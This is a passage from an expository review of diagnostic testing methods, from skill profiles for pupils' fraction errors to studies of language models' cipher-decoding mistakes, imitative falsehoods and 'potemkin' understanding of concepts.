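Both pupils scored one out of three. The first very probably has skill A and lacks skill B. The second probably has neither, even though he solved the hardest question, because someone who could add 1/2 and 1/3 should have managed the two easier questions. Perhaps he remembered seeing "1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6". A pattern of answers like his could expose fluent imitation, but the total score doesn't show it.

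### Estimating misconceptions as well as skills

DINA would classify Nora, who adds the tops and adds the bottoms, as lacking skill B, but it would not identify the misconception she has instead. Several variants put misconceptions into the table. In Bug-DINO, each column stands for a misconception, and a 1 means that the misconception would lead to a wrong answer on that question. People with none of the relevant misconceptions answer correctly at the rate 1 − s, and people with one or more answer correctly at the rate g.

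SISM estimates skills and misconceptions together. It uses two tables and gives each question four success rates, one for each combination of having or lacking all the skills and having or lacking a relevant misconception. It can therefore represent a pupil who has learned to find a common denominator but still sometimes adds the denominators, whereas DINA can only count those errors as slips.

Both of these models use only whether each answer was right or wrong. Laine Bradshaw and Jonathan Templin's SICM (Scaling Individuals and Classifying Misconceptions) uses the specific option a person chose. It gives each person a general ability, as in item response theory, plus a yes or no for each misconception. Higher ability makes a person more likely to choose the correct option, and a misconception makes them more likely to choose the wrong options linked to it. Jimmy de la Torre had earlier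 extended DINA to multiple-choice questions by letting individual options, not only whole questions, have their own row of skills.

Knowing which wrong option a pupil chose can reveal much more about her misconceptions than knowing only that she was wrong. In a simple example, two equally common kinds of pupil do badly on four-option questions. Those with Nora's misconception choose its distractor 85 per cent of the time and each other option 5 per cent of the time, while the rest guess evenly among the four. If a pupil gets two questions wrong, the probability that she has the misconception is 0.62. If she chose its distractor both times, the probability is 0.92, and if she chose other wrong options both times, it is 0.04.

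Researchers often discard information about which wrong answer a student chose. Le, Nissen and colleagues (2025), in *Applying cognitive diagnostic models to mechanics concept inventories*, fitted DINA to the answers of 19,889 physics students, 12,932 of whom had taken the Force Concept Inventory. They wanted to measure four broad skills, such as using vectors and reading graphs, so they scored every answer as right or wrong. This scoring did not distinguish students who thought that the truck pushes harder on the car from students who missed the question for other reasons.

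### When answers determine a profile

Answers can identify a profile only if no other profile gives the same chances of success on every question. If the only question were 1/2 + 1/3, pupils with neither skill, only skill A, or only skill B would all succeed at the guess rate, and testing more pupils would not help tell these profiles apart. To distinguish all the profiles, DINA needs at least one question per skill that requires only that skill.

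The worked example met this condition, but it also took the slip and guess rates as known. In practice researchers estimate them from the same answers, which takes a longer test. Three questions have eight possible answer patterns, whose frequencies give only seven independent numbers, but there are nine unknowns: three slip rates, three guess rates and three independent shares of the population. Yuqi Gu and Gongjun Xu worked out the exact requirement in 2019. Each skill must have a single-skill question and must appear in at least three questions overall. After one single-skill question per skill is removed, no two skills may have identical columns in the rest of the table.

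All of this assumes that the Q-matrix is correct. A test might have the first two fraction questions and three more that the designer lists as needing both skills but that need only skill A. A pupil who has only skill A will probably get everything right except the second question. With the same slip and guess rates as before, the probability of "A only" given those answers is 0.89 under the correct Q-matrix. The designer's Q-matrix instead gives "both" a probability of 0.90, which credits the pupil with the other skill even though she failed the only question that tested it.

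Errors in the table can show up in the estimated guess and slip rates. If the table lists a skill that a question doesn't need, people without that skill will still get the question right, which raises its guess rate. If the table omits a skill that the question needs, some people who have every listed skill will still get it wrong, which raises its slip rate. Le and colleagues used DINA to suggest corrections to a table that physics teachers had drawn up, then decided themselves which to accept.

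Experts can do this for a hundred questions but hardly for ten thousand, so researchers increasingly ask language models to fill in the table. Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj (2026) review the results so far in *Curriculum Brain*. On a 20-item reading test, the best language model's table agreed with a validated one at a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That was better than any of four human raters, but the other language models did worse than the humans. A repeat a year later with newer versions gave even lower agreement. Another group had a language model propose which misconceptions each question on a 26-item thermodynamics test could reveal. The model's best table fitted about 600 sets of answers better than the experts' table did.

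### Language models as test-takers

Four studies have applied these methods to language models. *From Scores to Skills* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses new questions based on the Chinese accountancy examination. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026) uses the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) estimates mathematical abilities from three existing tests. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines five tests of mathematics, science, puzzles and following instructions.

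| Study | Language models | Questions | Skills | Source of the Q-matrix | Statistical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuang and colleagues | 30 | 210 | 70 | three finance annotators | matrix factorisation |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,765 | 903 | 28 | grouping of similar texts, revised to fit the answers | DINA |
| Zhang and colleagues | 41 | three mathematics tests | 35 | a language model, with expert checks | neural network |
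| Arda and colleagues | 3,811 | 9,523 | 100 | a language model, then grouping of similar skills | neural network |

The neural networks represent each skill as a matter of degree. They predict the chance of a correct answer from the difference between the test-taker's level and the question's difficulty on each skill the question needs. Their connection weights can't be negative, so more skill never lowers the prediction. Unlike DINA, they have no built-in rule that a test-taker who lacks one of the needed skills can only answer correctly by guessing.

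Arda and colleagues describe two questions that show why this matters. One is a puzzle about people trading books, which requires following a sequence of events and tracking objects. Language models with both skills solved it 74 per cent of the time, those with only one solved it 33 or 22 per cent of the time, depending on the skill, and those with neither solved it 10 per cent of the time. This is roughly an "and" gate, although DINA would predict the same rate for models with one skill as for models with neither. The other question involves a word limit and a dialogue in Urdu. Language models with only the word-limit skill succeeded 97 per cent of the time, slightly more often than those with both skills, so an "and" gate would be wrong for this question.

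The book puzzle is weaker evidence for two separate skills than it looks, because language models that have both skills are also likely to be better at most things. Arda and colleagues contrast a model that has both skills and solves the puzzle with one that has only the first skill and fails. The models' names suggest that they have 70 billion and 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), respectively, so the larger one would probably do better on many puzzles unrelated to trading books.

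### Whether the profiles say more than scores

In the study by Liu and colleagues, ranking language models by average mastery gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.96. Any added information must therefore come from how mastery varies across skills. Some models were quite uneven. DeepSeek's averaged 0.58 for common divisors and multiples but 0.20 for operations on vectors. Qwen's mostly scored between 0.55 and 0.75 on every skill, so describing them as good at mathematics would be nearly as informative as listing their 28 scores.

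Kuang and colleagues found a larger gap between models' skill profiles and their scores. GLM4 mastered 40 of the 70 financial concepts, more than any other language model, but answered only 63 per cent of the questions correctly. One version of Doubao answered 84 per cent correctly but mastered 34 concepts. Doubao's knowledge could be broad but patchy, or the difference could be noise, since each concept had only three questions. Their method reproduced 94 per cent of the answers, but it had been fitted to those same answers, and a flexible enough method can reproduce almost any data it is fitted to. As a check, they pointed out that Claude 3.5 had failed all six questions on two concepts that the method classed as not mastered, but the raw answers already showed this.

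Zhang and colleagues used a harder evaluation, predicting answers to questions they had held back. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a method rates a question the language model got right above one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. Their method reached 0.80 to 0.89 within a test, and 0.77 to 0.86 when they estimated abilities on one test and predicted answers on another. The methods they compared it with scored 0.50, but two of these could not have done better, because they gave each language model the same chance of answering every new question correctly.

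So the gain might come from knowing which questions are hard for everyone rather than what a particular language model is bad at. Arda and colleagues predicted individual answers from 200 new language models with an AUC of 0.68 when they gave every model the same average profile. The AUC rose only to 0.69 when they fitted a separate profile to each language model's answers to 7,618 questions, so nearly all of the predictive accuracy came from information about the questions. The individual profiles helped more in predicting a language model's overall score on each of the five tests, where they cut the average error from 9.5 percentage points to 4.2.

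They also checked whether mastery of a skill correlates with success on new questions about that skill after controlling for other scores. The correlation was 0.35 after controlling for overall accuracy, compared with 0.22 when they shuffled the skill labels within each test. It fell to 0.135 after controlling for accuracy on each of the five tests, and to 0.021 after controlling for accuracy on each of the 38 sections in those tests. An ordinary table of scores by section would therefore have contained almost everything in the skill profiles.

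The profiles still have practical uses. Arda and colleagues used them to send each question to the language model most likely to answer it correctly, and got 65.7 per cent right, compared with 61.6 per cent for the best single model. Twenty well-chosen questions also gave as much information about a new language model's test scores as 100 random ones. But when they left two of the five tests out of the fitting, their predictions on those tests had an AUC of 0.47, no better than chance. If the profiles measured skills that language models carry from one test to another, the predictions should have been better.

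The profiles were very stable, with a correlation of 0.96 between repeated fittings. An alternative method without named skills showed almost no correlation between fittings, and at most 0.43 after the researchers aligned its results as well as they could. The profiles' stability comes from holding the Q-matrix fixed, though, so a wrong Q-matrix would give equally stable results.

Arda and colleagues' table of skills shows signs of being partly wrong. Three engineers accepted 84 per cent of a sample of 780 pairings of skill and question, but they were not looking for skills that the table had missed. One group of questions, labelled "Quadratic Formula", includes a problem about the greatest value of (*a* + *b*)/*a* for *a* and *b* within given ranges, which doesn't require the quadratic formula. When Arda and colleagues showed the labelling model a worked solution along with the question,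 it listed largely different skills. The overlap between the lists made with and without solutions was 0.37, compared with 0.73 for two runs without solutions. As with the mixed numbers, the skills depend on the method, and nobody knows which method the 3,811 language models used.

### From profile to understanding

All four studies record only whether each answer was right. Kuang and colleagues asked every question ten times but averaged the results, which removed variation that could help separate a slip from a bug. These studies therefore use only the first of the three parts of error structure, which items a solver gets wrong. A language model that added fractions by adding the tops and adding the bottoms would get the same profile as one that wrote random fractions. Some of the tests are multiple-choice, so a model like SICM could have used the chosen options, although the test writers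 may not have based the wrong options on misconceptions.

The statistics also treat test-takers as independent, but many language models are closely related, because developers often take an existing model and train it a little further. If fifty models descended from the same one all miss a question because of a quirk they inherited, the analysis counts fifty separate pieces of evidence about the question. Arda and colleagues looked for pairs of skills where having one usually goes with having the other, and repeated the search within five families of language models. Any two families shared only 9 to 31 per cent of the links found in either, so links that seem to reflect the structure of mathematics may partly reflect how the models are related. Language models from different developers may share mistakes too, which a later section examines.

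The choice of relatives also matters. In the data that Liu and colleagues used, descendants of LLaMA-2 averaged 28.5 per cent and those of the newer LLaMA-3 averaged 12.1 per cent. Liu and colleagues had dropped every language model that scored below 5 per cent, so perhaps only the strongest descendants of LLaMA-2 remained.

A language model can also get a high mastery estimate by memorizing answers. With a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2, each right answer multiplies the odds that the solver has the skill by 4.5, so five right answers multiply them by more than 1,800. That is reasonable if the answers are independent, but a language model that had seen all five questions in training would get the same estimate without having the skill. The MATH problems, which have been public since 2021, could have been in a model's training data. Researchers could test for memorization by adding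 columns to the Q-matrix for features that shouldn't matter, such as whether a question uses unusual numbers. Such features would lower an imitator's accuracy but not that of a solver that tracks the problem. None of the four studies included such a column.

Finally, slip and guess rates from people may not suit language models. For the 2,765 language models in their study, Liu and colleagues estimated an average guess rate of 0.15 and a slip rate of about one half, meaning that a model with every skill a problem supposedly needed still failed it about half the time. They attribute the high slip rate to the difficulty of the problems, but one would also expect it if the Q-matrix had left out skills or if the models had the skills only some of the time.

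Changing the slip and guess rates can reverse a diagnosis. Under the earlier rates, the pupil who got only 1/2 + 1/3 right had a 76 per cent chance of having neither skill. With a slip rate of 0.5 and a guess rate of 0.15, the same three answers make it most likely that the pupil has both skills, at 35 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for neither.

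## The view that mistakes following the statistics of text reveal imitation

Skill profiles estimate where a language model fails but don't explain why. McCoy and colleagues proposed an explanation that predicts some failures before testing. They reasoned as biologists do when they explain an animal's abilities by how it lives. Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds a year and dig them up months later, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely less on buried food. Similarly, a system trained mainly to predict text should do worse when the right answer is an unlikely string of words, even on a task like reversing a list. McCoy and colleagues also expected models to do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and to gain a smaller advantage when the question itself is likely text.

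They derived the effect of the answer's likelihood from Bayes' rule. A model that picks the most probable output for a given input is in effect looking for the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

P(output) is how likely the answer's text is in general, and P(input | output) is how well the answer fits the question. If only one answer fits, P(input | output) is zero for all the others, and P(output) makes no difference. But a neural network that has learned a task from examples will rarely learn those zeros exactly, so a wrong answer with a high P(output) can score above a right answer with a low one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model should behave as if it calculated the two terms separately, not that it actually does.

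### A cipher, letter by letter

Their main example is the shift cipher, a code that moves every letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet. With a shift of 13 (rot-13), "owl" becomes "bjy". Decoding it means counting 13 places back from each letter, going round from A to Z where necessary, so B gives O, J gives W and Y gives L. The code for "own" is "bja", which differs from "bjy" only in its last letter.

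McCoy and colleagues changed "own" to "owl" in the sentence "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", encoded the result and asked GPT-4 to decode it. GPT-4 ended the sentence with "own". The cipher turns L into Y and N into A, which are not easy to confuse, so GPT-4 probably wrote "own" because "their own" is a common phrase.

This can happen even in a model that decodes letters quite well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives "bjy" a probability of 0.99 if the word is "owl" and 0.001 if the word is "own". The letters then favour "owl" by 990 to 1. But if "own" is 10,000 times as likely as "owl" at the end of that sentence, "own" is still about ten times as likely overall. If the model had given "bjy" a probability of exactly zero for "own", it would have answered "owl" however common the phrase with "own" was.

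GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake on other sentences, turning "chanted" into "changed" and "otters" into "others". Across the sentences altered in this way, both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 wrote the expected word more often than the correct one. So the theory had predicted which wrong answers would appear, as a good theory of children's bugs does.

GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of ordinary sentences correctly from rot-13, but only 13 per cent of sentences that McCoy and colleagues had made unlikely by replacing and shuffling words. Decoding one letter at a time takes the same work in both cases. When GPT-4 had to put reversed lists of words back in order, its accuracy fell from 97 per cent when the answer was a likely sentence to 53 per cent when it was an unlikely one.

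The mistakes also changed with the rarity of the cipher. In rot-13, wrong answers were usually close to the right one, differing by an average of 3.4 single-character edits. With a shift of ten, which is rare online, the average was 68.4. GPT-4 decoded one sentence in this cipher, about a doctor of humanities who founded a newspaper, as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Bayes' rule would lead one to expect this, since a model's answer depends more on which text is common when the model has learned less about how the code works.

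Some mistakes don't fit this explanation. With a shift of two, GPT-4 turned "This decision was influenced by the political climate" into "This decryption was engineered by the programming language". "Decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision". McCoy and colleagues suggest it came from the instructions, which mentioned ciphers and decoding. The wrong answer still depended on surrounding text that should have been irrelevant, but it was not the most likely text overall.

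Sorting tasks give cleaner evidence that a task's frequency affects accuracy. GPT-4 put 80 per cent of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32 per cent into reverse alphabetical order, a task mentioned about 150 times less often in a large sample of web text. With numbers, where the two orders are mentioned about equally often, it scored 82 per cent in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order. This suggests that the gap for words did not arise simply because sorting backwards is harder.

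McCoy and colleagues said that unlikely answers are harder for these models, not impossible. A better model or prompt could raise every score without contradicting them, as long as the gap between scores on likely and unlikely answers remained whenever there were enough mistakes to measure it.

### What happened in later models

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was a good test because its developers had trained it to reason by writing out intermediate steps before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely outputs to 92 per cent for the most likely. o1 was much more accurate than GPT-4 on both, but likelihood was a better guide to its failures than to GPT-4's. GPT-4 failed on unlikely sentences less than twice as often as on likely ones (87 against 49 per cent),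 whereas o1 failed more than six times as often (53 against 8 per cent).

On the original tests, o1 did about as well on rare tasks as on common ones, but its scores were so high that there was little room for a difference. McCoy and colleagues therefore made the sorting lists harder by using only words that begin with "i", and o1 then did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. They also counted how much text it produced while working. It formed acronyms from first letters with 100 per cent accuracy and from second letters with 99.9 per cent, but used far more text on the second letters, a difference that a test recording only answers would have missed.

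Evidence from newer models is less direct. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4o decoded all of the ordinary English it was given when each letter was shifted three places, as in the famous Caesar cipher, but only 80 per cent at a shift of six and 68 per cent at nine. The larger shifts are rarer online but also require more counting, and either difference could explain the decline. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models averaged 96 per cent on standard probability exercises and 59 per cent on counterintuitive ones. Many of the counterintuitive problems needed only elementary methods, but they were not the same problems as the standard exercises, and people find such problems hard too.

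*The Shared Word* (2026) compares models with people on Dutch puzzles that ask for one word to fit several clues. More common answers were easier for both, with an association between frequency and accuracy of 0.45 for models and 0.34 for people. Some effect is reasonable in these puzzles because rare words are harder to think of, but that reason doesn't apply to ciphers.

It is therefore unclear how much of o1's 45-point gap remains in the leading models of late 2026. They would probably decode short rot-13 messages almost perfectly, so a useful repeat of the test would need longer messages or more unusual codes, and would have to stop the model from writing a decoding program.

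Researchers still disagreed in July 2026, when Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) interviewed people on both sides of the wider dispute. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, suspects that reasoning models do "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to the former. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed a well-known set of failures reported by Apple researchers, attributing them to a training quirk in obsolete models. Two months earlier, an OpenAI model had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics for which there was no written solution to copy. Its solution could still be described as a combination of familiar steps, but so could a mathematician's proof.

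### Familiar words with unfamiliar meanings

Contracts provide a more practical test of the same idea. A distribution agreement might define "Trademarks" as the names listed in Exhibit A and, many pages later, require the distributor to report any unauthorised use of the Trademarks. If a rival uses a similar name that isn't on the list, the distributor doesn't have to report it under this clause. Someone who saw only the reporting clause would probably think the distributor did have to report it.

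In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions of this kind with and without the relevant definition. Some questions came from real contracts. For others, they invented the vocabulary of a trading desk and a restaurant group to control whether each term was an ordinary word with a new meaning, a made-up word, or an ordinary word with its usual meaning. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers without definitions.

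| Type of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar word, new meaning | 44.2 | 36.5 |
| Made-up word | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Familiar word, usual meaning | 14.8 | 4.2 |

The redefined words caused more mistakes than the made-up words, which the models had probably never seen, so rarity alone can't explain the mistakes. The redefined words caused more because they already had a meaning that pointed to a wrong answer. This fits the Bayesian argument that an unlikely right answer is most at risk when a likely wrong one can replace it.

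Supplying the definition fixed most of the mistakes on the invented vocabulary. It corrected 209 of DeepSeek's 229 errors on 761 questions and introduced only six new ones, raising accuracy from 70 to 97 per cent. When DeepSeek instead wrote its own definition from what it had learned in training, accuracy barely changed, because this fixed 86 errors but created 79.

Definitions helped much less in the contracts. GPT-5.6-terra answered 1,500 questions, chosen to include many difficult ones, and got 320 wrong. With the definitions, it corrected 163 of these errors, about half, but got 83 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. A contract's definition may refer to another clause or to a missing exhibit, so it doesn't always give the model enough information to answer. The answer key, drafted by a language model, is also less trustworthy for the contracts. When two other models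 checked samples of the questions, both agreed with the key on 18 of 20 invented questions but only 13 of 20 contract questions.

A person who had never seen the definition would make much the same mistakes, giving a familiar word its familiar meaning and reaching a plausible wrong answer, so these mistakes are weak evidence of imitation. A better test is whether a model changes its answer when it sees the definition. Wu and Xiao tried this with 1,244 questions written by people, in which the prompt gives a word a new meaning. Each question formed a minimal pair with a version that lacked the redefinition. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning 99.8 per cent of the time and used the ordinary meaning about 98 per cent of the time when there was no redefinition. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the new meaning only 63 per cent of the time, so imitation is a more plausible explanation for that model's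 mistakes.

### Falsehoods that people write

Sometimes the likely text is false because people often write false things. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions on which many people hold false beliefs or repeat superstitions. For example, a model asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot might answer that you will get arthritis. Lin, Hilton and Evans called such answers imitative falsehoods, meaning false statements that a model produces because they are likely given its training text.

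The best model that Lin, Hilton and Evans tested gave truthful answers to 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for people. Larger models were generally less truthful, although they did better on ordinary trivia questions with similar wording. We would expect this if larger models had learned the patterns of human writing more accurately, including the false claims people often repeat. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote many of the questions to catch GPT-3 out and dropped some that it reliably got right, so the questions were not a neutral sample. The scores are for models from 2021, but the idea is still useful.

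When a child gives the same wrong answer every time, a teacher has some reason to suspect a misconception. That inference is weaker for a model, which could give the arthritis answer every time simply because the sentence is common. Missing information can also produce stable mistakes. Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek each of their invented questions ten more times, and it repeated the same wrong answer all ten times on 93 of the 229 questions it had first got wrong. DeepSeek had not formed a false theory of what the words meant in that restaurant group, since nobody had told it that they had a special meaning there.

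One can test whether a stable mistake reflects a belief by looking for its consequences in less familiar text. A model that treats knuckle-cracking as a cause of arthritis should also count the habit as a risk factor when it reads the history of a patient with sore hands. If the mistake appears only in answer to the well-known question, the model is more likely to be repeating a sentence from its training text. Finding the mistake in new cases as well would be evidence of something more like Nora's misconception about fractions, whatever text the model learned it from.

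### A bias on top of a real procedure

The main reply to the imitation view is that a solver can follow a sound procedure and still lean towards likely answers. People do this when they read. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment by Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013) in which people read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. These readers understood English grammar but allowed for the chance that the writer had left out a word, which is usually sensible. McCoy and colleagues did not test people on the ciphers, but they think that people decoding rot-13 would probably also write "own" for "owl" and would be less affected than models by the likelihood of whole sentences.

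Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tried to separate the bias from the procedure. They had GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 decode seven-letter words by writing down each letter before giving the whole word. They varied the likelihood of the answer by using words that ranged from common ones such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", and they varied the amount of counting and the frequency of the cipher by using shifts from 1 to 25.

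An imperfect counting procedure should fail more often when it has more steps. Decoding a shift of *n* takes *n* steps backwards or 26 − *n* steps forwards, so a solver that takes the shorter way needs at most 13 steps per letter. If each step had a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the solver would decode 93 per cent of seven-letter words correctly at a shift of 1, 43 per cent at a shift of 12, and 93 per cent again at a shift of 25. A solver that only recalled familiar codes should not improve at 25, because that shift is hardly ever used.

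GPT-4's accuracy did fall and then recover in this way. With shifts from 20 to 23, its wrong letters were often those reached by counting the right number of places in the wrong direction. This looks like a fault in a procedure, which would be odd to find in a mere imitator.

A shift of 13 was the one exception to the pattern. It needs the most counting, yet accuracy jumped there, presumably because rot-13 is so common online. GPT-4 therefore showed signs of both memory and counting. When Prabhakar and colleagues gave it the same task with numbers in place of letters, it scored almost perfectly, so it could carry out the shifts when letters and words were not involved.

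The written steps show where likelihood had an effect. The table gives results for 100 common words and 100 nonsense words at each of two shifts.

| | Written letters all correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of 4, common words | 26 | 53 |
| Shift of 4, nonsense words | 21 | 8 |
| Shift of 13, common words | 16 | 70 |
| Shift of 13, nonsense words | 16 | 26 |

GPT-4 wrote down the letters about equally well for common words and nonsense, but there was a large difference when it combined them into an answer. As Prabhakar and colleagues explain, a model that had written S, T, A, Z might answer "STAY", which is correct if the Z was a mistake but wrong if the word really was "STAZ". At a shift of 4, GPT-4 reached the right answer from faulty letters for 34 of the common words but only one of the nonsense words.

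At a shift of 13, GPT-4 also gave the right final answer for 19 nonsense words after decoding their letters wrongly. A preference for likely words can't explain these, because a string like "xcbrouw" is unlikely. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had also memorised a way to get from rot-13 text to the answer, which it could use when its letters were wrong. They conclude that it combined memorisation with a noisy, probabilistic form of reasoning. Judging by the final score alone, a reader would have put the errors on nonsense words down to a failure to decode letters, when the larger problem came after the decoding.

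A good test should therefore change the likelihood of the right answer while keeping the procedure and number of steps the same, and should separately change the number of steps and the familiarity of the task. It should also change how strongly the question supports the right answer. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, write the relationship as

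*y* = *u* + *δ* + noise,

where *y* is the model's log-odds for an answer compared with some reference answer, *u* is its standing preference for that answer, and *δ* is the evidence in the prompt. They asked three small models which shift had produced a string of random letters. Random letters favour no shift, so *δ* is zero and the answers reveal *u*. None of the models treated the 26 possible shifts (including no shift at all) as equally likely. The two Gemma models favoured small shifts, while the Llama model spread its preferences more widely and gave more weight to large ones.

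Measuring *u* shows that a bias exists, and increasing *δ* tests whether the model has a procedure that can overcome it. If a model writes "own" for "owl", the tester can supply a table of the alphabet or encode the word twice. A biased decoder should switch to "owl" once the evidence is strong enough, while an imitator should keep writing "own". Prabhakar and colleagues did something similar when they gave GPT-4 the position of every letter and had it do the shifts as arithmetic. Its accuracy improved but still jumped at a shift of 13. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), automatically written instructions helped models more on rare shifts than on common ones, possibly because the instructions explained what to do when the count runs past the end of the alphabet. Clearer instructions could therefore fix at least part of the trouble with rare ciphers.

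## The view that models misunderstand in ways no person does

A model that decodes "owl" as "own" may still understand the cipher. Mancoridis and colleagues worry about a model that misunderstands the concept itself but still passes an exam, because exams are designed to catch the misunderstandings people have and the model's is not one of them.

One of their examples is the haiku, which schools usually teach as three lines of five, seven and five syllables. A teacher can check whether a pupil understands the pattern without asking them to judge every poem ever written. Someone who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way, so a well-chosen question will expose the mistake.

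### Keystone sets and potemkins

Mancoridis and colleagues write X for the set of all texts relevant to a concept, including possible examples and possible definitions. An interpretation is a function f: X → {0, 1} that gives 1 to the texts it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f*, is correct. The set F_h contains the interpretations that people can have, right or wrong, and F_l contains those that models can have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts such that

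if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*.

In other words, a person who gets everything in S right has the concept right.

Suppose people misunderstand "haiku" in only three ways. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, some accept any three-line poem, and some know the pattern but insist that the poem must be about nature. Suppose also that a machine judges haikus perfectly except that it rejects any poem containing the word "seven". The table shows which poems each would accept.

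| Poem | Correct answer | 5-8-5 | Any three lines | Must be about nature | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5, about frost | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 5-8-5, about frost | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| 5-7-5, about a tax bill | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 5-7-5, about seven frosts | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

The second and third poems form a keystone set. Anyone who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 or accepts any three lines gets the second one wrong, and anyone who thinks the poem must be about nature gets the third one wrong. The machine gets both right but fails on the fourth. Mancoridis and colleagues call this kind of failure a potemkin, after the sham Potemkin villages. A model has potemkin understanding if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in a keystone set but f ≠ f*, and each x where the two differ is a potemkin.

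Keystone sets are therefore a valid test for models if models have the same misunderstandings as people (F_l = F_h). The test also works if models have only some of those misunderstandings. But a single potemkin shows that passing the exam does not guarantee that a model understands the concept. A model that gets 95 per cent on one random sample of exam questions should still get about 95 per cent on another, though people usually set exams to learn what someone can do outside them.

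### Defining a concept and using it

To look for potemkins in real models, Mancoridis and colleagues used each concept's definition as its keystone, reasoning that if a person can clearly define a haiku, we trust that they understand what one is. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) notes that people have long taken fluent explanations as a sign of understanding, and warns that this habit may mislead us when the explanation comes from a machine.

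Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The 32 concepts were 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time, or 211 times out of 224. Mancoridis and colleagues then looked at how well each model used the concepts it had defined correctly, in three tasks:

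- classifying: deciding whether an example was a true instance of the concept;
- generating: writing an instance under extra constraints, such as using dialogue and including the word "gravity";
- editing: changing or completing a text so that it became an instance, or stopped being one.

GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. But when asked to finish the third line of an ABAB poem whose first line ended in "out", it chose "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't. It also stated the triangle inequality, under which any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, but then gave an impossible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. Any length between 5 and 9 would have worked.

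The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. (The conference version prints 0.44 for classifying, but its figures for the seven models average 0.55.)

The figure of 0.55 doesn't mean that the models got 55 per cent of the examples wrong. Someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification errors:

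potemkin rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy).

The models made the fewest mistakes when classifying, even though that task has the highest reported rate, at 0.55 compared with 0.40. The classification rate is scaled so that 1 means no better than chance, and 0.55 means that the models got 27.5 per cent wrong. The other two rates are plain percentages.

Doubling the error rate is reasonable if a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest. It will be wrong on half of its guesses, so twice its error rate is the share of questions it guessed on. But a potemkin is supposed to come from a wrong interpretation, not from guessing. The pupil who insists that a haiku must be about nature will reject every haiku about a tax bill, and doubling her error rate would count each of these mistakes twice.

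Without the doubling, the results also look different in the three fields. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers, averaged over the seven models.

| | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |

In psychology, the models were better at writing examples of a bias than at spotting one. In game theory, they were much better at recognising examples than at writing them. A model with a faulty idea of, say, the sunk cost fallacy (persisting with something because of what one has already spent on it) should have trouble with both tasks, so the tasks themselves probably caused many of the mistakes.

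The psychology examples to be classified came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists decided by majority vote whether each post showed a particular bias, and some of these decisions may have been close. The game theory examples had clear answers, but writing them meant meeting demanding constraints. One prompt asked for a game with an equilibrium in which a given player chooses the first action with a set probability. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. For Player 1 to choose the first action 30 per cent of the time, the writer has to adjust Player 2's payoffs, because Player 2 must have no reason to prefer either action. It would work to give Player 2 a payoff of 7 when both choose their first action, 3 when both choose their second and 0 otherwise, since 0.3 × 7 = 0.7 × 3. Someone who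 can define an equilibrium could easily change the wrong player's payoffs.

Another of the possible constraints could not be met if taken literally. It required a symmetric game in which no payoff appears twice, even across the two players. In a symmetric game the players can swap places without changing anything, so every payoff appears at least twice. But this constraint could explain at most one failure per model, and Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed on every game.

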